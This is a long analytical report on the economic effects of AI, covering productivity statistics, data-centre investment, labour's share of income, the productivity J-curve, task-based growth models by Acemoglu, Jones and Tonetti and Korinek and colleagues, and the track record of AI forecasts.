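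Even the yearly figure is not a measure of what AI contributes. Output per hour can rise because firms give each worker more equipment, without any improvement in methods. Economists separate the two with the formula

growth in output per hour ≈ a × growth in capital per hour + growth in total factor productivity

where *a* is capital's share of income. If *a* is 0.4 and capital per hour grows by 3%, output per hour grows by 1.2% with no technical progress at all. American productivity growth has been higher in recent years than in the 2010s, but Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the change came before generative AI spread.

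The clearest effect of AI on the economy so far is spending on the equipment that runs it. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates that investment in data centres and their equipment is about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects an average of about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than America's railways, electrification or highways took in their time. Five large technology companies invested about $97 billion in 2020 and are on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, when their spending will exceed their operating cash flow for the first time.

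That spending adds surprisingly little to American output. Furman, an economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's own model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without it. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend. He assumes that 75% of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad, and imports do not count towards GDP. What remains is

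1.3% × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%

which is close to the model's answer of about 0.3%. The rise in share prices that came with the boom made households richer and more willing to spend. With that included, GDP was about 0.6% higher than it would otherwise have been, and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower.

These gains come from building AI and would have been about the same if the data centres had turned out to be useless. Furman deliberately leaves gains from using AI out of his simulation. He believes a small increase is beginning to show, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". The boom could also end without any change in how useful the models are. He estimates that losing both the construction and the stock-market gains would cut growth in the following year by about half a percentage point.

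Prices can help distinguish the economic effects of building AI infrastructure from those of using AI. When AI makes work cheaper, the prices of the services it helps produce should fall relative to others. An investment boom raises the prices of the inputs builders need. So far, the rise in input prices is easier to see. Carollo and colleagues report rising prices for memory chips and other data centre inputs, and say the effects have been large enough to raise headline inflation. Software prices have also risen, though better features may explain some of the increase.

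Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has meanwhile fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. One possible reason, based on Furman's model, is that the Federal Reserve responds to the extra demand with higher interest rates, which make housing and other projects more expensive.

### Labour's share of income

Workers are also receiving a smaller share of US national income. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of it in the third quarter. If that continues, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which workers received less than half.

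The connection with productivity is a matter of definition. Labour's share is total pay divided by the value of output, which can be rewritten as

labour's share = (hourly pay / output per hour) / price of output

The part in brackets is unit labour cost. It fell at an annual rate of 0.7% in the third quarter, according to Newsroom America, because productivity grew faster than pay. Prices rose at the same time, so labour's share had to fall.

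The fall in labour's share of income is poor evidence that AI has begun to replace workers, although replacing them would have this effect. The investment boom brings high profits to companies that make chips or rent out computing, and weak hiring makes it harder for employees everywhere to ask for higher pay. Labour's share had also been drifting down for about two decades before ChatGPT. If AI were the main cause, the fall should be steepest in industries that use AI heavily, and larger there than before 2022.

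### How reorganisation can hide early gains

Supporters of large language models have a good reason to discount weak productivity figures. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) argues that official statistics understate the benefits of a general-purpose technology in its early years and overstate them later. To use the technology, firms have to retrain staff, rewrite procedures and organize their data. This work creates an asset of lasting value, but the statistics mostly count what it costs and leave out the asset.

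A hypothetical company with 1,000 employees produces $200 million a year. It assigns 50 of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Measured output drops to $190 million with the same number of employees, so measured productivity falls by 5%. True productivity has not fallen, because the company also produced $10 million worth of new procedures, which measured output leaves out. The next year the 50 return to their old jobs, and the new procedures raise everyone's output by 8%, to a total of $216 million. Measured productivity is now 13.7% higher than the year before, although the true improvement is 8%. On a graph, the dip and steep rise form a J shape.

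Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that, counting such hidden investment tied to computers and software, American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher by the end of 2017 than official figures showed. But that difference built up over decades, and the same reasoning limits how much of AI's effect official figures could be missing now.

If *s* is uncounted investment as a share of output, then in the early years

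measured growth ≈ true growth − yearly change in *s*

Reorganisation lowers measured growth only when firms devote an increasing share of their effort to it. A firm that devotes the same share every year has lower measured output but the same growth rate. Uncounted investment would have to rise by 3% of GDP to hide one percentage point of growth a year for three years. On Furman's figures, that is about $1 trillion a year, more than the country spends on data centres.

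American firms are unlikely to be reorganising on that scale when executives use AI for an hour and a half a week and nine in ten see no effect. A few tenths of a percentage point a year is more plausible. The J-curve can therefore explain why a modest gain does not show up in the statistics, but a boom would still be visible in them.

### Slow diffusion, weak technology or a delayed surge

The national figures for 2026 are consistent with three explanations: AI is useful but few people use it much yet, it disappoints even its heavy users, or its gains are still to come. Data from firms that use AI intensively would better distinguish between these explanations, because each implies different results for those firms.

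| | Slow diffusion | Weak technology | Delayed surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity at heavy users | Rises soon after adoption | Hardly rises, even after years | Flat or falling at first, then rises steeply |
| Use of AI across firms | Grows steadily from a low level | Levels off or falls as interest fades | Grows together with heavy spending on retraining and reorganisation |
| National productivity | Rises gradually with hours of use | Stays on its old trend | Below trend, then well above it |

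Of these explanations, weak technology is the hardest to defend, at least in software. The gain from one model to the next in METR's pilot was large, and the speed-ups that AI companies report for their own research would be difficult to explain if the tools did not work. The share of large firms using AI also rose by about ten percentage points between February and October, when it would have fallen if firms had found AI disappointing. The evidence outside software is less conclusive because it comes from a few experiments with older models, one of which found no significant benefit.

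Slow diffusion fits the rest of the evidence best. When most organisations have tried AI but not changed how they work, one would expect light use, few reported effects and small changes in employment. For the same reason, a surge may still come. Factories got most of their gains from electric motors only after rebuilding around them, and few firms have yet begun the equivalent with AI.

All these measurements also lag the technology. The Danish data end in 2024, the executives answered before spring 2026, and the Federal Reserve's staff finished most of their analysis in June. Today's strongest models came out after that. If they are good enough to do whole pieces of work for ordinary firms, the first signs should appear in payroll and productivity statistics in 2027 at the earliest.

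Better data could reveal AI's economic effects sooner. The Census Bureau could ask firms how many hours their staff and agents spend on tasks with AI, and link the answers to tax records of sales and payroll. A large employer could give randomly chosen offices full access and training a year before the others, and compare output before and after. Whole offices would have time to reorganise, which single developers in a trial cannot do.

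Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years and to cut employment by 0.7%, while employees expect it to raise employment by 0.5%. The executives' forecast implies productivity growth of less than half a percentage point a year. National productivity growth can vary by more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, so even if the forecast is right, productivity statistics alone will not confirm it by 2029.

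## Economic models and expert forecasts

Productivity statistics can't yet show how much AI adds to output, so economists estimate the effect on the whole economy from the share of work that AI can do and the saving on each task. Their results range from less than 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of 15% a year. Several of the models share a basic formula, so much of that range comes from different inputs.

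### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel prize in 2024, made the best-known cautious estimate that year. In the published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), he uses a standard result called Hulten's theorem to turn savings on single tasks into a gain in total factor productivity:

productivity gain ≈ share of GDP from affected tasks × average cost saving

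Earlier studies suggested that AI could affect about 20% of work, and that using it would be profitable for about 23% of that within ten years. Multiplying the two gives 4.6%. For the saving, Acemoglu averaged two experiments and got 27% of labour costs. Labour is only part of what a task costs, so the saving on the whole task is about 14%. The gain over ten years is then

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

He lowered this to about 0.5% because the experiments covered fairly easy tasks, and he expected AI to save less on harder ones.

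Newer evidence has made both inputs outdated. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to what LLMs can do profitably. One of the two experiments was an early version of the customer-support study, whose workers used a much weaker model than today's. Even so, doubling both the share of tasks and the saving would raise the ten-year gain only to about 2.6%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with more generous inputs and got a gain of about 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times Acemoglu's figure. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* attributes the gap to the different assumptions behind the two estimates.

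*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that the formula counts savings on existing work but omits the most important ways AI could raise productivity, above all through research. The essay argues that productivity growth might double if more fields could make discoveries with large amounts of computation. This is a fair criticism of any claim that 0.66% is the total effect of AI, though faster research may take a long time to raise output.

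Acemoglu remained cautious in a July 2026 essay, which 虎嗅网 published in Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026). He expects AI to be able to replace people completely in less than 5% of work over the next ten years. His earlier figure of 4.6% is similar, but it included tasks that AI would only make cheaper. He cites the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was already 95% accurate in 1997 but gave consumers almost nothing for two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems.

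Part of Acemoglu's position is that developers should build tools that complement people, such as software that warns a teacher which pupils are likely to struggle. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he suggests that AI companies may be creating "distorted intelligence", because pursuing a goal autonomously is not the same as having general intelligence.

### Why the last tasks matter most

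Suppose a publisher needs 1,000 hours of work to produce a textbook, and every textbook needs the same mix of tasks. If AI does half of the work at no cost, the same staff can produce two textbooks in the time that one used to take. If AI does nine tenths, they can produce ten. When a share s of the work costs nothing and staff can move to the rest, output is multiplied by

1 / (1 − s)

In the time it once took to write one textbook, a person could write two if half the work were automated, ten if 90% were, and 100 if 99% were. An AI system that can do most of a job may therefore have a disappointing effect until it can do nearly all of it. Economists call the tasks that still need a person bottlenecks or weak links.

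Real economies are a little more flexible than this publisher. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily people can use more of a cheap task in place of an expensive one. It is 0 if the mix is fixed, and at 1 or above no task is essential. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, show that making a share s of the economy's tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by

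(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the publisher's rule applies. Small changes in σ matter a great deal:

| Share of the economy automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (all cognitive work) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nine tenths | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

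Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3, at which free and unlimited cognitive work would raise GDP by only about 18%. That figure assumes the output of all other tasks stays fixed, so it leaves out whatever the displaced workers do next. If they doubled the labour available for the remaining jobs, with the same machines and buildings, the gain would be about 48%, which is still small for a technology that could do everything a person does at a computer.

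The same logic applies to research. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors that, if AI did all non-physical research work, output would rise up to 15-fold in computer science and statistics but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. The publisher's rule gives the same multiples if physical work makes up about 7% of research in computing and between a quarter and a third in the laboratory sciences.

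### Two futures from the history of automation

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would have been lost. If most of the benefit continues to come from using machines for more kinds of task, the generality of LLM-style systems matters more for growth than how well they do any one thing. But the data are rough. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks firms had automated in each period, a step they call "heroic".

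In their model, automation then leads to more automation, because research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the larger economy funds more research. They ran the model at two speeds. In the slow version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same task, as they have done across American private business. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend.

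The fast version uses a gap of 9.5 points, taken from the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In practice, an infinite income means the model is no longer a useful description. These figures come from a March 2026 draft and are labelled there as subject to change. By July, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) was quoting 13% growth for 2040.

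Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number Φ, which measures how strongly new ideas help to produce more ideas. If Φ is below 1 and the population grows at rate n, growth finally settles at

Φn / (1 − Φ)

In the slow version, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1%, which gives growth of 19% a year in the distant future. With Φ at 0.90, it would be 9%. In the fast version, Φ is about 2 and growth explodes. This sensitivity to Φ makes the model unreliable for predicting the 22nd century, but the model does give a good reason to expect a slow start, because in the slow version an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that never will.

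The fast version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the recent growth in output per hour, so it does not fit present data. But the slow version assumes that AI resembles earlier machines, most of which could do only a few tasks each. A system that takes on new tasks on request might remove many weak links at once. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks automation will come much sooner than the model allows. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also sees weak links as the main reason the two camps expect such different growth.

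Weak links may speed up AI's harms even as they delay its benefits. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link can damage the whole chain. For example, someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software to attack the financial system.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones also worked on a more detailed model, which the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company, published in September 2026. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, begin with Acemoglu's formula but split the share of affected tasks in two. One part is the share of tasks that AI can help with, m, and the other is how often people actually use it for them, d. With a for the productivity gain, measured in logarithms, and labour's 60% share of income,

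productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

The model divides workers into cognitive occupations, such as managers, professionals and office staff, and everyone else. AI can either help a cognitive worker do a task or do the task without the worker. When AI does the task alone, income moves from workers to the owners of computers and other capital. Wages in cognitive occupations adjust slowly, so firms also lay people off, and the displaced workers need time to find jobs in other occupations. Pay in those occupations rises because workers there do the tasks that have become scarce.

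| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP growth (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
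| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, total factor productivity is about 3% higher than without AI, but GDP is 8.3% higher because firms buy more equipment once it can do more of the work, making the stock of capital almost 14% larger. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher, but workers' share of it falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay is therefore almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and owners of capital receive nearly all the gain.

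The scenarios differ in their assumptions about how fast AI and its use advance and how disruptive each use is for workers. All three start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all work. That share would have to grow by about 35% a year to reach the 2030 figure in the modest scenario, 85% in the substantial one and 140% in the extreme one. Almost all of the difference in outcomes appears after 2027, so the weak effects measured so far cannot rule out any of the three scenarios.

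The starting point can also be used to check Acemoglu's estimate. With 1.4% of work and the gains per task that Korinek and colleagues assume for 2026, the formula gives a productivity gain of 0.25% to 0.38% so far, which is already 40% to 60% of what he expected over ten years. This makes his estimate look low but does not refute it, because the gains per task are assumptions drawn largely from trials.

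Faster research adds little in this model. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030, because discoveries accumulate slowly and research still needs physical work. This weakens the objection that Acemoglu ignored research, at least for the next few years. However, Korinek and colleagues leave out any feedback from research to AI itself. If AI research speeds up as much as Cotra thinks, the model's user would have to account for it by entering higher values for m and a.

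Jones's two papers give growth of about 6% and 15% for 2030 in their fastest cases. They differ mainly in how quickly AI takes over tasks. Jones infers that speed from the history of computers in one paper and assumes it in the other. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, and they leave out robots, financial crises and the possibility that more people lose their jobs because the unemployed spend less.

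### Coordination and demand

These models treat an economy as a collection of tasks, but firms also have to coordinate those tasks. According to EconoTimes, the economist Alex Imas and co-authors distinguish two thresholds. The first is when AI becomes competent at individual tasks, and wages and prices change gradually while industries keep roughly their present structure. The second is when AI agents become good enough at coordinating work within firms, and employment, wages and market concentration could change abruptly.

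Coordination gets harder as organisations grow. A team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of 100 has 4,950. Firms pay for managers and meetings to handle this, and at some size the cost outweighs the benefit of growing. If AI agents could coordinate cheaply, a well-run firm might expand very quickly and take most of its rivals' customers. Task-based forecasts would miss such a jump. There is little evidence so far on how close agents are to coordinating this well, and their trouble with an organisation's unwritten knowledge suggests that they may be some way off.

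The economist Diane Coyle objects instead that such models concentrate on what AI can supply and neglect what people want. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she gives the example of artificial light. In the mid-19th century people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light, and by the late 20th century they had to work less than half a second. Yet electricity generation is now only about 2% of Britain's GDP, and printing 0.5%. Both technologies are essential, but they no longer drive growth because people already have as much cheap light and text as they want.

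To see how this might apply to AI, suppose a translation costs $1,000 and customers buy 100 a year. If AI cuts the price to $10 and they buy 1,000, they spend $10,000 instead of $100,000. Growth then depends on what else they want to buy with the $90,000 they save. Coyle expects demand to shift towards human relationships, trust and handmade goods.

The bottleneck models already contain part of this argument. When tasks are hard to substitute, spending moves away from whatever becomes cheap and towards work that still needs people. But the models rely on the assumption that people will want the extra output. Coyle argues persuasively that AI may end up as a small share of the economy. AI could still add substantially to growth along the way, just as electricity made a large contribution to American manufacturing in the 1920s before its benefits became ordinary.

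### What forecasters expect

The economist Tom Cunningham has charted published forecasts of AI's effect on growth, and those by economists and AI insiders fall into separate groups. The Forecasting Research Institute found a similar division in 2022 when it asked participants in a forecasting tournament for the probability that economic growth would exceed 15% in at least one year before 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, lowered their estimate from 5% to 2.5% during the tournament, while AI experts stayed at 25%. In a later project, people worried about AI's dangers and sceptics spent weeks examining each other's reasons, but their forecasts did not converge.

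Their expectations for the next few years differ much less. In the institute's March 2026 survey, the median academic economist, AI company employee, AI policy researcher, accurate forecaster and member of the public all expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but the median forecast for annual GDP growth was only 2.5% in every group.

Forecasters who share a median can still disagree about extreme outcomes. Someone who gives an 80% chance to growth of 2.5% and a 20% chance to growth of 15% has the same median as someone who is certain of 2.5%. But the first person's mean forecast is 5%, and they have far more reason to prepare for upheaval. The probability of the extreme outcome may matter more for policy than the median.

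Expectations about jobs are just as divided, including among economists. In a Wall Street Journal survey of 16 leading economists, cited in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected AI to cause no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. A month later, more than 200 economists, AI researchers and Nobel laureates signed a statement urging action on AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) uses the term "the alarmed" for those who expect demand for labour to collapse across much of the economy within a few years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years.

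The public's views vary even more. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP about 8% higher by 2030. But 39% of respondents expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by that year, while 40% said it never would. About 30% thought AI would save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

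### Who has been right so far

Forecasts of what AI can do have often been too low. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Cotra set her forecast of time horizons for the end of 2026 a little above the long-run trend, but it looked too low within weeks.

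Some bold forecasts about AI capability have not come true. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra kept to a 10% chance that AI would take over all AI research and development by the end of 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, people still direct that work. This is weak evidence about whether 10% was the right estimate, but it shows that she was right not to assume the fastest outcome.

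Forecasts of practical effects have more often been too high. Before METR published its first trial with programmers, it asked experts to predict the result. Economists expected AI to cut the time for each task by 39%, and machine-learning experts expected 38%, but AI had slowed the programmers down. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ radiologists ten years later.

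This record is short, and people remember the most embarrassing forecasts best. Still, the errors suggest that AI specialists are more reliable about what systems will be able to do than about how quickly those systems will change workplaces. Economists' caution about adoption has held up better, though they predicted the trial's result no better than AI experts did. Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs could still come true by 2030.

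One way to combine the two kinds of expertise is to mix the inputs of Korinek and colleagues' model. Suppose AI becomes as capable by 2030 as in their extreme scenario, but people use it as rarely as in the modest one:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 ≈ 5%

Total factor productivity would be about 5% higher than without AI, compared with 3% in the substantial scenario and 13% in the extreme one. If people used equally capable AI for 60% of suitable tasks instead of 20%, the formula would give a gain three times as large. Forecasting growth before 2030 therefore requires estimates of how fast firms will adopt AI and how capable it will become. AI agents that could do much of the work of adoption would change both estimates.
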